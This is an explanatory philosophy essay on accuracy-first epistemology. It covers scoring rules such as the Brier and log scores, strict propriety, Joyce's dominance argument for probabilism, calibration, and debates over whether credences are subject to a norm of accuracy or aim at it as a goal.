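# What It Means to Say That Credences Aim at Accuracy

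## How is a credence scored for accuracy?

Accuracy-first epistemology is a programme in the theory of knowledge. Its starting idea is that a degree of belief, or credence, is better the closer it is to the truth. Its defenders try to derive the rules of rational belief from this idea, including the rule that credences should obey the axioms of probability. Their slogan is that credences aim at accuracy. Joyce (1998) proved the programme's founding theorem in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, and Richard Pettigrew surveys later work in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011, last revised 2023).

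A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, which philosophers represent by a number from 0 to 1. A person who is 70% sure that she switched off the gas has credence 0.7 in the proposition that she did. Her credences in all the propositions she has opinions about make up her credence function. A true proposition has truth value 1 and a false one has truth value 0, so we can measure how far a credence is from the truth. Her credence about the gas is 0.3 from the truth if she did switch it off and 0.7 from the truth if she didn't.

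Joyce holds that a credence works like an estimate of a truth value, while a full belief works like a guess. He takes the distinction between guessing and estimating from Richard Jeffrey. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats is right or wrong, and a near miss gets no credit. An estimate is better the closer it comes to the actual number, so 3.27 can be a sensible estimate even though nobody ever gets 3.27 hits. Similarly, a credence of 0.7 is not defective just because no proposition has truth value 0.7.

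### The Brier score and the log score

An inaccuracy measure is a function that assigns a penalty to credences depending on how the world is. Statisticians call it a scoring rule, and machine learning researchers usually call it a loss. Most of what follows uses two measures.

The Brier score has its name from Glenn W. Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for grading forecasts of the form "the chance of rain is 30%". It squares the distance between credence and truth value. For a credence *q* in one proposition, the penalty is

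(1 − *q*)² if the proposition is true, and *q*² if it is false.

For several propositions, add up the penalties. (Joyce averages them instead. For a fixed list of propositions this changes no ranking, and all the figures below are sums.)

The log score takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what turned out true. For one proposition the penalty is

−ln *q* if the proposition is true, and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is false.

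| Credence | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Log, if true | Log, if false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier and log penalties both shrink as the credence moves toward the truth value, so for a single proposition they always rank two credences the same way for accuracy. The Brier penalty for one proposition can't exceed 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for certainty in a falsehood.

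### Strict propriety

Now take someone who does not yet know whether a proposition X is true. Her credence in X is *p*, and her credence in its negation is 1 − *p*. What penalty should she expect from a credence *q*, which may be her own or some other number? By her lights there is probability *p* of a penalty of (1 − *q*)² and probability 1 − *p* of a penalty of *q*². Her expected Brier penalty is therefore

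*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

Multiplied out, this is *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², which is the same as

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not contain *q*, so her choice of *q* does not affect it. The first term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive everywhere else. Her expected penalty is therefore lowest at her own credence and increases by the square of the distance from it. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for *q* = 0.7, 0.25 for *q* = 0.5, and 0.30 for *q* = 1.

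The log score behaves the same way. The expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope in *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is negative below *p*, zero at *p* and positive above it.

A measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms expects their own credences to be less inaccurate than any others. Some natural-looking measures are not strictly proper, such as the unsquared distance between a credence and the truth value.

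Economists want strict propriety for a practical reason. If an employer docks a forecaster's pay by a strictly proper score, she expects to lose the least pay by announcing what she really thinks. Philosophers need a different reason, because people aren't paid for their credences. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), adapts one from Allan Gibbard. If a person's credences lead her to expect that some other set of credences is more accurate, her own opinions give her a reason to stop relying on them. Joyce compares her to someone who asserts "X, but I don't believe X". But some credences are plainly rational, such as 1/6 for each face of a die known to be fair, so an accuracy measure that puts their holder in this position must be a bad one.

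The argument's scope depends on how many credences count as plainly rational. To cover every probability function, Joyce also argues that any of them could give the objective chances, and that a person who learned that one did would be right to adopt it. Alan Hájek objected that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may not have chances. Pettigrew, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, adds that ethics and mathematics may raise the same problem. So strict propriety has decent support, but it is still a debated assumption.

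### The dominance argument for Probabilism

Probabilism is the norm that credences should obey the axioms of probability. Logical truths get credence 1 and contradictions get 0. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. So credences in X and in its negation must add up to 1.

The calculation in the last section can't establish this norm, because it assumed that the two credences were *p* and 1 − *p*. Joyce made essentially this complaint against Roger Rosenkrantz, who had tried to justify the axioms by telling people to minimise expected inaccuracy. Joyce argued that an expectation only really makes sense for someone whose credences already obey the axioms.

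An older defence of Probabilism, the Dutch book argument, uses bets. Someone with credence 0.6 in both X and its negation will regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if X is true, and also for one that pays a dollar if X is false. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and is certain to collect $1. Joyce grants that this is imprudent, but he worries that losing money is a practical failing, while an epistemologist wants to know what is wrong with the credences as a picture of the world.

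If someone has a credence of 0.6 in X and 0.6 in not-X, her Brier penalty when X is true is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. When X is false, the two terms swap places and the total is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So she can tell, without knowing anything about X, that the second pair is more accurate than her own. The second pair *dominates* the first, which means it has the lower penalty in every possible world. A world here is a consistent assignment of truth values, whether or not anyone could hold the credences there.

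A graph with the credence in X on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other shows why this always works. The ideal point is (1, 0) if X is true and (0, 1) if X is false, and the Brier penalty is the squared distance from a person's point to the ideal one. Pairs of credences that add up to 1 lie on the line between the two ideal points. A perpendicular dropped to that line from any point off it lands closer to both ideal points. By Pythagoras, each squared distance falls by the squared length of the perpendicular. In the example, that reduction is 0.02. Joyce's own illustration starts from 0.6 in X and 0.2 in its negation. The perpendicular lands on 0.7 and 0.3, and the penalty drops from 0.20 to 0.18 if X is true and from 1.00 to 0.98 if X is false.

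This can't happen to points on the line if the measure is strictly proper. Suppose some other pair had a lower penalty than 0.5 and 0.5 whether X turned out true or false. Then a person with credences 0.5 and 0.5 would expect the other pair to have a lower penalty than their own. But on a strictly proper measure, a person with those credences expects every other pair to have a higher penalty.

Total penalties can be meaningfully compared only when they cover the same list of propositions. A person with credence 0.5 in X and no opinion about its negation has a total penalty of 0.25, half that of a person with credence 0.5 in both. Averaging the penalties solves this problem but creates another, because someone whose only credence is 1 in a logical truth then has a perfect score. Jennifer Carr raised the problem of comparing people who have opinions about different propositions, and it is still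 debated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Joyce's 1998 theorem generalises the example to any inaccuracy measure that meets six conditions. Under such a measure, for every credence function that violates the axioms of probability, there is another that obeys them and is less inaccurate in every possible world. Most of the conditions are mild. For instance, the penalty must depend only on the strengths of the credences and the truth values, and it must fall when one credence moves toward its truth value while the rest stay the same.

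The most contested condition is that if two different credence functions are equally inaccurate, the one halfway between them must be *less* inaccurate than either. Joyce's motivation was that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Patrick Maher pointed out that this thought supports only the weaker condition that the halfway function is no more inaccurate than the other two, and he proved that the theorem fails under that condition.

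In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce concedes that not all of his 1998 conditions were well justified, and that he had not adequately defended the other half of the claim, that credences obeying the axioms are never dominated. Later mathematicians and philosophers closed both gaps by a different route. They proved that on every continuous and strictly proper measure, each credence function that breaks the axioms is dominated by one that obeys them, and no credence function that obeys them is dominated.

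Pettigrew sketches the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agendas, States of the World, and Probability Functions*. It follows the picture above, but replaces squared distance with the extra penalty that a person with one set of credences expects another set to receive. For the Brier score and one proposition, this is the (*q* − *p*)² from before. The dominating credences are the closest ones by this measure. The argument now depends mainly on strict propriety, which seems to me a better basis than the condition about compromises.

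### How to build an accuracy argument

Arguments in this family combine a measure of epistemic value with a decision rule, then use a theorem to show that the two together yield a norm for credences. In the argument for Probabilism, the measure can be any continuous, strictly proper inaccuracy measure. The decision rule, borrowed from the theory of practical choice, is to reject an option if another does better in every possible world and is not itself dominated.

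The same measure yields a different norm when combined with a different decision rule. Conditionalization is the norm for learning. If a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in X should be her old credence in "X and E" divided by her old credence in E. For example, before a roll of a fair die, her credence in a six is 1/6. Her new credence should be (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3 if she learns that the number is even, and 0 if she learns that it is odd.

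Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that if someone knows she will learn which of several exclusive possibilities is true, the updating plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize. Suppose she will learn whether the number on the die is even or odd, and consider only her credence in a six. If she plans to stay at 1/6 whatever she learns, her expected Brier penalty is 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36. If she plans to conditionalize, her expected penalty is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 in the even case and 0 in the odd case. Each case has probability 1/2, so her overall expected penalty is 1/9, or 4/36. No other plan does as well. Her old credences in the even numbers, rescaled to add up to 1, give a six 1/3, so by strict propriety 1/3 is the credence with the lowest expected penalty in the even case.

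The argument for conditionalization uses the rule of maximising expected accuracy, which presupposes that the person's starting credences obey the probability axioms, so the argument depends on Probabilism. It also concerns only which *plan* she should adopt. It would take a further argument to show that she should carry out the plan once she has the evidence.

### Is accuracy the only thing that matters?

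The most common reason given for caring about the measure is veritism, the claim that accuracy is the only basic epistemic value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* credits the term to Alvin Goldman, and *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* takes the claim as the first premise of the dominance argument. A veritist can still admire credences that fit the evidence or cohere with one another, but she has to show that these qualities are good because of their connection to accuracy. Joyce makes the weaker claim that accuracy is an overriding epistemic value, and leaves open whether there are others.

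The obvious objection is that fitting the evidence seems to be a virtue in its own right. In an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These violate Probabilism, so other pairs, such as 0.55 and 0.45, dominate them on the Brier score. But every pair that dominates yours has a number other than 0.7 for heads, and 0.7 is the only number your evidence supports. Comparing accuracy across worlds therefore seems to favor credences that don't fit your evidence.

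Veritists reply that the rules of evidence also follow from accuracy, given the right decision rule. In this case, the rule is to minimize the expected penalty, calculated from the known chances. Your pair has an expected penalty of 0.51, the dominating pair 0.465, and the pair 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible, 0.42. Pursuing accuracy therefore yields the credences that the evidence supports, as long as the penalties are weighted by the chances. In his supplement, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy page on veritism, Pettigrew proposes to recover the principles of evidential support in this way, one at a time.

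I think this is a partial success. Christopher Meacham objects that the decision rules may be incompatible and that some of them do not seem purely truth-directed. The coin case supports his second objection, because someone who cares only about accuracy still needs a reason to use the chances as weights. Pettigrew grants that a full justification would have to explain what makes chances special.

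### Calibration is something else

People often confuse accuracy with calibration. A person is perfectly calibrated if, for every *x*, the proportion of true propositions among those to which she gives credence *x* is *x*. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a perfectly calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony tried to justify Probabilism by appealing to calibration, and Joyce explains at length in his 1998 paper why he rejects this approach.

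In his example, the first two of four propositions are true and the last two are false. Ann (the names are added here) has credence 1/2 in all four. Half of them are true, so her calibration is perfect. Bob has credences 1, 1, 1/10 and 0. His calibration is slightly off, because the only proposition to which he gives 1/10 is false. Yet each of Bob's credences is closer to the truth than Ann's. His Brier penalty is 0.01 and hers is 1.

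Calibration would also be a strange guide for setting credences. Suppose Carol has credences 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in four propositions, with strong evidence for the first two, and then learns that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to stay confident in the first two and lower the others to nearly zero. But she can *guarantee* perfect calibration by ignoring her evidence and lowering the first two to 0.5.

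The two notions are still connected. If a person must give the same credence to every proposition on a list, the Brier score is best when that credence equals the proportion of truths. With *k* truths among *n* propositions, the penalty is *k*(1 − *x*)² + (*n* − *k*)*x*², which is lowest at *x* = *k*/*n* by the same algebra as before. Ann's 1/2 is the most accurate *uniform* credence, but she could be much more accurate by giving different credences to different propositions.

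### Three readings of the slogan

Philosophers describe this shared mathematics differently. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) start from the norm that an agent "ought to minimize the inaccuracy of her partial beliefs". Joyce wrote in 1998 that a rational agent must strive for accurate credences, but in *Accuracy and Coherence* he describes scores as "tools of evaluation" for third parties and denies that believers choose their credences to get a low penalty.

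The slogan that credences aim at accuracy has at least three readings. On the constitutive-norm reading, a state is a credence partly because it is subject to a standard of accuracy. On the goal reading, accuracy is an end, and credences are right to the extent that having them serves it. On the evaluative reading, credal states are better or worse depending on their accuracy, but no one is required to bring accurate states about. The scoring formulas alone don't settle which reading is correct, because on all three, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in a proposition and its negation have a lower penalty than 0.6 and 0.6.

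## Is a standard of accuracy part of what a credence is?

The constitutive-norm reading comes out of an older debate about full belief, the state of simply taking something to be true. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "belief aims at truth" in the early 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* lists three things he meant by it: that we assess beliefs as true or false, that to believe something is to believe that it is true, and that a person who says "I believe that it's raining" is asserting, in a qualified way, that it is raining.

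The phrase "belief aims at truth" is a metaphor, since beliefs "do not contain little archers trying to hit the target of truth" (Engel 2005, *Truth and the Aim of Belief*). Most philosophers now use it for a single feature that sets belief apart from other states of mind, which is that a belief is mistaken if it is false. A child who believes that the sofa is a boat has made a mistake that she would not make by only imagining it.

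### What the aim explains

Williams used the aim to explain why nobody can believe at will. If a woman could make herself believe that she is rich just by deciding to, she would know that she could acquire this belief whether or not it was true. Williams argued that she could then hardly regard it as a belief, "as something purporting to represent reality". Engel notes that many philosophers have questioned whether this proves that believing at will is impossible, but the fact Williams was trying to explain is familiar. Someone who hears of a large reward for believing that today isn't sunny has a reason to want the belief, but the reward doesn't help her form it when she looks out of the window.

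Nishi Shah starts from a related fact, which he calls transparency. Someone who asks whether to believe that the bank is open on Saturday ends up asking whether the bank *is* open on Saturday. Shah explains this by saying that the concept of belief includes a norm. Anyone who understands the concept takes "should I believe this?" to mean "should I form an attitude that I ought to have only if this is true?", and so looks for evidence that it is true. Other philosophers use the aim of belief to explain why "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd even though it could be true.

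### A norm and a regularity

A constitutive norm applies to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. Ralph Wedgwood compares such norms to the rules of chess. The rules partly make the game what it is, and pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as a chess move only if we can assess it by those rules. Players can still cheat. In the same way, a belief has to be subject to the norm, but it can violate the norm by being false and still be a belief.

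A constitutive regularity concerns how a state in fact behaves. People normally drop a belief when they see that it is false, but keep a desire when they learn that it is unsatisfied. Williams thought that a state is an empirical belief only if people typically come to have it because their senses are working. Engel accepts this regularity but thinks that it leaves out what people ought to believe. A woman who believes X, and that if X then Y, *ought* to believe Y. If she doesn't, she has gone wrong, and a description of what beliefs usually cause doesn't capture that.

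David Velleman defines belief by how people regulate it. Believing, he writes, is "regarding a proposition as true with the aim of accepting it as true". Someone who merely supposes that the bank is open also treats that as true for a while, but she isn't trying to be right about whether it is open. Velleman allows that the aim can be a conscious intention or can be carried out by some system within the person.

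Shah argues that a disposition to follow the truth can't by itself explain both wishful thinking and conscious deliberation about what to believe. The disposition would have to be weak enough to let wishes produce beliefs, yet strong enough that people who are deliberating can't treat their wishes as reasons. A norm fits both cases, because it guides a person only when she is using the concept of belief. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) combine the disposition and the norm. They hold that to conceive of an attitude as a belief is both to conceive of it as regulated for truth and to apply to it the standard of being correct if and only if it is true.

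The normative account also has problems. Conor McHugh and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen object that Shah needs the norm to move people as soon as they recognise it, and norms don't usually work like that. Many people accept that they ought to exercise but don't do it. Wedgwood argues separately that, necessarily, all true beliefs are correct and all false ones incorrect, so this must be part of the essence of belief. But a necessary feature need not be an essential one. In Kit Fine's example, Socrates is necessarily the only member of the set that contains just Socrates, yet belonging to that set is not part of what it is to be Socrates. The case for a constitutive norm therefore rests mostly on how well it explains facts like transparency.

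### Do the explanations carry over to credences?

The arguments about belief carry over to credences only in part. If a fair coin has landed out of sight, nobody can raise her credence in heads to 0.9 for a reward, so credences resist the will much as beliefs do. But Williams's explanation of what is wrong with believing at will doesn't apply to credences. He objected that the believer could have acquired her belief whether or not it was true, and the same holds of the rational credence of 0.5, which she would have whether the coin had landed heads or tails. A credence of 0.9 is wrong because her evidence doesn't support it.

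Transparency also works differently for credences. A man deciding how confident to be that the bank is open asks how strongly his evidence supports its being open. He can't first settle whether it is open, because then he would be certain. These facts seem to favour an evidence norm for credences over a truth norm. A defender of the constitutive-norm reading has to show that the demand for evidence comes from a demand for accuracy, and whether she can depends on how she states the norm.

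### Two standards for credences

The simplest version copies the norm for full belief. *Against the Truth Norm*, a paper critical of the whole idea, states it as a requirement to have credence 1 in all truths and 0 in all falsehoods. Engel thinks that even for full belief the norm should be weaker, requiring that people believe something only if it is true. They would then not have to believe every truth, such as how many blades of grass are in their gardens. A similar norm for credences would apply only to propositions in which a person has a credence, and would require that credence to be 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

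A credence of 0.6 in X violates this norm whether or not X is true. So does a credence of 1/6 in rolling a six, and so does nearly every credence that a sensible person has about the weather or the news, which means she will knowingly break the norm most of the time. Everyone has some false full beliefs too, but nobody can pick out one of her current beliefs and call it false without sounding like someone who says "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't". By contrast, "my credence in rain is 0.6, and it violates the norm" would be obviously true from the number alone. If people were disposed to follow this norm in deliberation, as Shah's explanation of transparency would suggest, they would feel some pressure to swap 0.6 for 0 or 1, but they don't.

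The usual reply is that the norm states an objective "ought", which ignores the limits of a person's evidence, while rationality concerns a subjective "ought", which allows for them. For example, a walker reaches a fork after dark and can't tell which path leads home and which leads into a bog. Objectively, she ought to take the path home. But given what she knows, she ought to wait for daylight, even though waiting is certainly not the best option. A credence of 0.6 is a hedge of this kind, and *Against the Truth Norm* holds that an objective epistemic "ought" must not permit hedges.

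So a rational person can break the norm without being any less rational. But the norm as stated is incomplete. If it is raining, credences of 0.6 and 0.1 both break it, and nothing in the norm makes 0.1 worse than 0.6.

A graded standard does better than one that only requires credence 1 in truths and 0 in falsehoods. In *The Right Thing to Believe*, Wedgwood (2013) argues that the truth norm can be extended to partial beliefs, and in *Measuring Beliefs’ Incorrectness* he discusses incorrectness as a measurable matter of degree. On a graded standard, a credence is less incorrect the closer it is to the truth value, and a credence that matches the truth value is not incorrect at all. Competitive diving is therefore a better comparison than chess, where a move is either legal or illegal. Judges score every dive, and a diver who gets less than full marks hasn't broken a rule.

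The principle that closer is less incorrect doesn't determine which credence a rational person should have. Wedgwood considers the thesis that the rationality of a system of beliefs depends on how its *expected* incorrectness, calculated with what he calls the rational probability function, compares with that of the available alternatives. This comparison requires measuring incorrectness on at least an interval scale, where the sizes of differences are meaningful, as with degrees Celsius.

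The choice of scale has large effects. Suppose the rational probability of rain is 0.6, and compare a credence of 0.6 with certainty that it will rain.

| Measure of incorrectness | Expected incorrectness of 0.6 | Expected incorrectness of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the truth value | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Squared distance (Brier) | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Both measures count a credence as less incorrect the closer it is to the truth. But if the probability of rain is 0.6, the first measure makes it rational to be certain of rain. Only a strictly proper measure makes 0.6 the best credence in that case.

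With such a measure, the graded standard can explain why a person who wonders how confident to be should consult her evidence. The explanation is that the credence that matches the rational probability has the lowest expected incorrectness, but this takes the rational probabilities as given. Someone who only wants to say what the standard for credences is can accept that, but someone who hopes to derive the rules of evidence from the standard would be assuming much of what she wants to derive.

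### Littlejohn's objection

In 1998, Joyce extended the norm to credences on the grounds that people should want their partial beliefs to be accurate for the same reasons that they should want their full beliefs to be true. Littlejohn, in *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, denies that the reasons are the same.

He argues that true beliefs are good when they make facts available to a person as reasons. A man can be angry with his neighbour *for the reason that* she took his newspaper only if he fully believes that she took it. A middling credence might make him watch the doorstep, but it can't give him that reason. A woman who suspects rain may take an umbrella, but she can regret that it is raining only if she believes that it is.

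Littlejohn also describes a case in which a belief is true but the good is missing. A man inside a machine that simulates experience seems to see his baseball team reach the playoffs. By coincidence, the team really has just reached them. His belief is true, but he has lost touch with the world, and the team's success is not his reason for smiling.

These cases count more against veritism than against the constitutive norm. The man in the machine has a belief that is worthless but still correct, like a true belief about the number of blades of grass. Littlejohn leaves open that partial beliefs may be good in some way nobody has yet identified. But he does block Joyce's quick inference from full belief to credence, so if accuracy is the standard for credences, the argument for it has to rest on the nature of credences themselves.

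He also argues that a person who wants less inaccuracy has a reason to stop having opinions. His character Agnes has credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.4 in its negation. Dropping her opinion about the negation would halve her total Brier penalty whether or not the proposition is true. A possible repair is to treat a credence of 0.5 as exactly as good as having no opinion, and to count anything closer to the truth as a gain. But then having credence 0.5 in both a proposition and its negation is exactly as good, in every possible world, as having credence 0.5 in the proposition and no opinion about its negation. Littlejohn regards the second state as irrational, and the repaired theory can't explain why.

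Here the constitutive-norm reading has an advantage over any view that treats accuracy as something to produce more of. A person who never plays chess makes no illegal moves, but nobody would say that makes her good at chess. The standard of accuracy applies to the credences people have, just as the rules of chess apply to the moves people make. Agnes doesn't meet the standard any better by having fewer credences, but the standard also gives her no reason to form any.

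### Credences and guesses

Another way to connect credences to truth is through guesses, which can be true or false even though a credence strictly between 0 and 1 can't. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, uses guesses to define accuracy. Suppose a person has to choose between two propositions and wants only to choose a true one. Her credences license her to choose whichever she is more confident of, or either if she is equally confident of both. Her credences are more accurate the more often they license true guesses rather than false ones. Horowitz counts only questions with one true option and one false one, since nobody deserves credit for choosing correctly between two truths.

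This may look too coarse, because if it is raining, credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in rain both license the guess "rain" over "no rain". Horowitz responds by looking at more questions. In an example she takes from Gabrielle Kerbel, Susan has credence 0.8 in a true proposition and Matthew has 0.6. Each has to choose between that proposition and the proposition that a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads lands heads. Susan chooses the first and is right. Matthew chooses heads and has a 30% chance of being wrong.

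Extending the example to many coins leads back to the scoring formulas. Let a person with credence *q* in a proposition face the same choice with coins of every bias *c* from 0 to 1, all equally common. If the proposition is true, she guesses falsely only when *c* is greater than *q* and the coin lands tails, which has probability 1 − *c*. Her average rate of false guesses is therefore

∫ (1 − *c*) d*c*, taken from *q* to 1, which is (1 − *q*)²/2.

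If the proposition is false, she makes a false guess that counts only when *c* is less than *q* and the coin lands heads, so the average is *q*²/2. These averages are half the Brier penalties. If coins with biases near 0 and 1 count for more, with weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), the same calculation gives the log penalties, −ln *q* and −ln(1 − *q*). So choosing between the two measures amounts to choosing which guesses matter most.

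Horowitz doesn't build her theory on totals like these, and she grants that it supports "closer is better" only in a limited form. If someone has no opinions about coins, or about anything else that could serve the same purpose, credences of 0.8 and 0.6 might license the same guesses. Horowitz needs a similar assumption, that a person's opinions are rich enough, to show that rational people will regard their own credences as the best prospect for accuracy.

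The account makes good sense of the idea that a credence of 0.6 can get something right, which the norm of 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods could not. It also ties credences to guessing, which more plausibly aims at truth. Owens (2003) argued in *Does belief have an aim?* that an aim at truth explains the main features of guessing but not the corresponding features of belief. Even so, Horowitz's theory is about what accuracy is. To get the constitutive-norm reading, one would have to add that a state must license guesses to be a credence.

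### Truths that become false when believed

The best-known objection to the truth norm comes from Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*. Suppose it is raining and Mia doesn't believe that it is. Then the sentence "It is raining and Mia doesn't believe that it is raining" is true. If people ought to believe whatever is true, Mia ought to believe it. But if she did, she would believe that it is raining, so the second half would be false, and she ought *not* to believe the whole. Roy Sorensen calls such truths blindspots. The norm seems to violate even a very weak version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which a person ought to do something only if she could do it while it was still what she ought to do.

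Engel's weaker norm avoids this problem because it never requires Mia to believe anything. The problem is harder to avoid for credences. Let B be the proposition that it is raining but Mia's credence in rain is below 1. Suppose it is raining and she has credence 0.99 both in rain and in B. Then B is true, and her Brier penalty for it is 0.0001. Because B is true, the norm for credences requires her to have credence 1 in it. By the probability axioms, she would then also have credence 1 in rain, which would make B false and raise her penalty for B to 1. She could get a perfect score on both propositions with credence 1 in rain and credence 0 in B, but 0 is the opposite of the credence in B that the norm required.

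But the norm doesn't specify which facts her credences should match. *Against the Truth Norm* argues that if they are the facts as they actually are, the norm demands credences that would be inaccurate if she had them. If instead she ought to be as she is in worlds where she knows everything, then she ought to believe that she is omniscient. She also has no obligation to believe that there are cats, because she could have been omniscient in a world without cats. The paper adds that we can't set these cases aside as puzzles, because many ordinary propositions, such as that someone is secretive, are partly about a person's own beliefs.

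In *The Right Thing to Believe*, Wedgwood replies to Bykvist and Hattiangadi by examining the structure of normative concepts and how they apply to belief. One reply of this general kind is that when we call a belief correct, we compare it with the facts in the situation where someone holds it. Mia doesn't believe the blindspot, so she has no belief in it to assess. If she came to believe it, her belief would be false and therefore incorrect. The verdicts on the two situations differ, but neither is an instruction to move from one to the other. Whiting, in *Should I believe the truth*, similarly argues that the objection depends on assuming that correctness concerns what a person ought to do.

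A defender who makes this reply gives up the "ought", so she must explain what makes the standard a norm. As Shackel (2014) points out in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, the norm would be trivial if "correct" just meant "true", and philosophers generally agree that "correct" has to be a normative term. The constitutive-norm reading may require only that a false belief be open to criticism in a way that a false supposition is not, which is much weaker than a requirement to believe every truth. The graded standard can work the same way. It scores whatever credences Mia has in whatever situation she is in, and B is a problem only for someone who treats the scores as instructions.

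### What must a state be like for the norm to apply?

Being able to score a number for accuracy doesn't show that the number is subject to a norm of accuracy. A scoring formula can be applied to any number between 0 and 1, whether it comes from a coin, a trained neural network or a person. For example, if a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, the Brier penalty is 0.09 if it lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails, but the coin hasn't made a mistake when it lands tails.

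Having a content that can be true or false isn't enough either, since hopes and suppositions have that. A tendency to act as if the content were true also isn't enough, because people who are pretending act that way too.

Philosophers who locate the norm in the *concept* of belief may require the believer to recognise it. Engel says that thinking of oneself as believing something involves at least tacit recognition of the norm. This would be too strong a condition on having a credence, because infants and dogs seem to be more or less confident of things and presumably have no concept of belief. If the norm belongs to the *nature* of the state, as Wedgwood thinks, the holder doesn't have to recognise it, just as people drank water long before anyone knew it was H₂O. But then some other fact about the state has to make the norm apply to it.

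The most promising candidate is the regularity that Shah and Velleman combine with the norm. A credence would then rise and fall at least roughly with the evidence, and guide what the person expects and chooses. Suppose a football fan tells everyone that her team has a 90% chance of winning, but bets as if the chance were 30% and changes her bets when the goalkeeper is injured. Her credence is about 0.3, so the standard of accuracy should apply to that number.

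## Is accuracy a goal that credences should serve?

A standard of accuracy can apply to a credence even if nobody tries to meet it. The goal reading is the stronger claim that we should judge a credence by how well holding it serves accuracy, much as we judge a diet by how well it keeps a person healthy.

Many accuracy-first epistemologists write about accuracy as a goal. Joyce (1998) requires a rational agent to "strive to hold a system of partial beliefs" that she judges likely to be at least as accurate as any other she might adopt. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, start from the idea that the rationality of conditionalizing depends entirely on whether we can reasonably expect it to produce "epistemically good outcomes". Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, describe norms such as Probabilism as "good means toward the end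 of securing accuracy". This language leaves open whose goal accuracy is and what a credence has to do to serve it.

### Whose goal?

The claim that credences have accuracy as their goal could mean that the thinker intends to be accurate. It could also mean that the function of whatever system produces the credences is to produce accurate ones, or that accuracy is a value and people ought to have the credences that promote it.

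In *The Sources of Epistemic Normativity*, Castro (2018) defends a view close to the first of these for full belief. He holds that forming a belief just is trying to form a true one. This explains why nobody can believe for money that 2 + 2 = 5, because anyone who intended to believe a falsehood would be intending to believe both truly and falsely. Castro thinks that a bare norm that beliefs ought to be true can't explain this, because people often do what they ought not to do.

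An intention to match the truth value doesn't carry over well to credences. A forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain knows that her credence doesn't match the truth value, which is either 0 or 1. At most she can intend to get as close as her evidence allows. But then her aim already includes respect for evidence, which the accuracy-first programme was supposed to derive.

Another objection is that people can have reasons for beliefs on subjects they don't care about. If a man with no interest in chess reads that Petrov won yesterday's tournament, he has a reason to believe it, although none of his goals depends on it. Castro, who credits this objection to Thomas Kelly, replies that evidence doesn't always give people a *genuine* reason to believe things. On his view, the rules of evidence have the same kind of force as the rules of etiquette or of a game. This may be right, but it is a big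 concession for anyone who hoped that the value of accuracy would explain why we should follow the norms of rational belief.

Castro's reply to another objection is harder for a veritist to use. Owens pointed out that guesses also aim at truth, yet nothing is wrong with an unjustified guess. Castro answers that beliefs aim to be *non-accidentally* true. But suppose a woman reads her tea leaves and comes to have credence 0.99 in a claim that happens to be true. Her Brier penalty is 0.0001, the same as that of someone who reached 0.99 by careful research. If credences aim to avoid this kind of luck, they aim at something besides accuracy.

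The idea of a function avoids some of these problems. A heart's function is to pump blood, although the heart doesn't intend anything. Similarly, the parts of the brain that produce credences might have the function of producing accurate ones. This would cover the credences of infants and dogs, as well as those that adults never think about, such as their confidence that the floor will hold.

Natural selection is the usual explanation of how credences could have accuracy as a function, but it favors accuracy only when accuracy helps an animal survive and reproduce. Suppose that leopards cause 5% of rustles in the grass, and that an animal loses 1 unit of fitness by running away and 100 by staying near a leopard. If it stays after a rustle, it loses 5 units on average, so it should run. An animal with credence 0.05 in a leopard and a correct idea of the danger will run. So will an animal with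 credence 0.9 that treats staying near a leopard as a loss of only 2 units. The two do equally well here. The accurate animal gains an advantage only when the same credence has to guide several decisions with different stakes. So selection gives some support to the view that accuracy is a function of credences, but it does so because accurate credences are useful for action.

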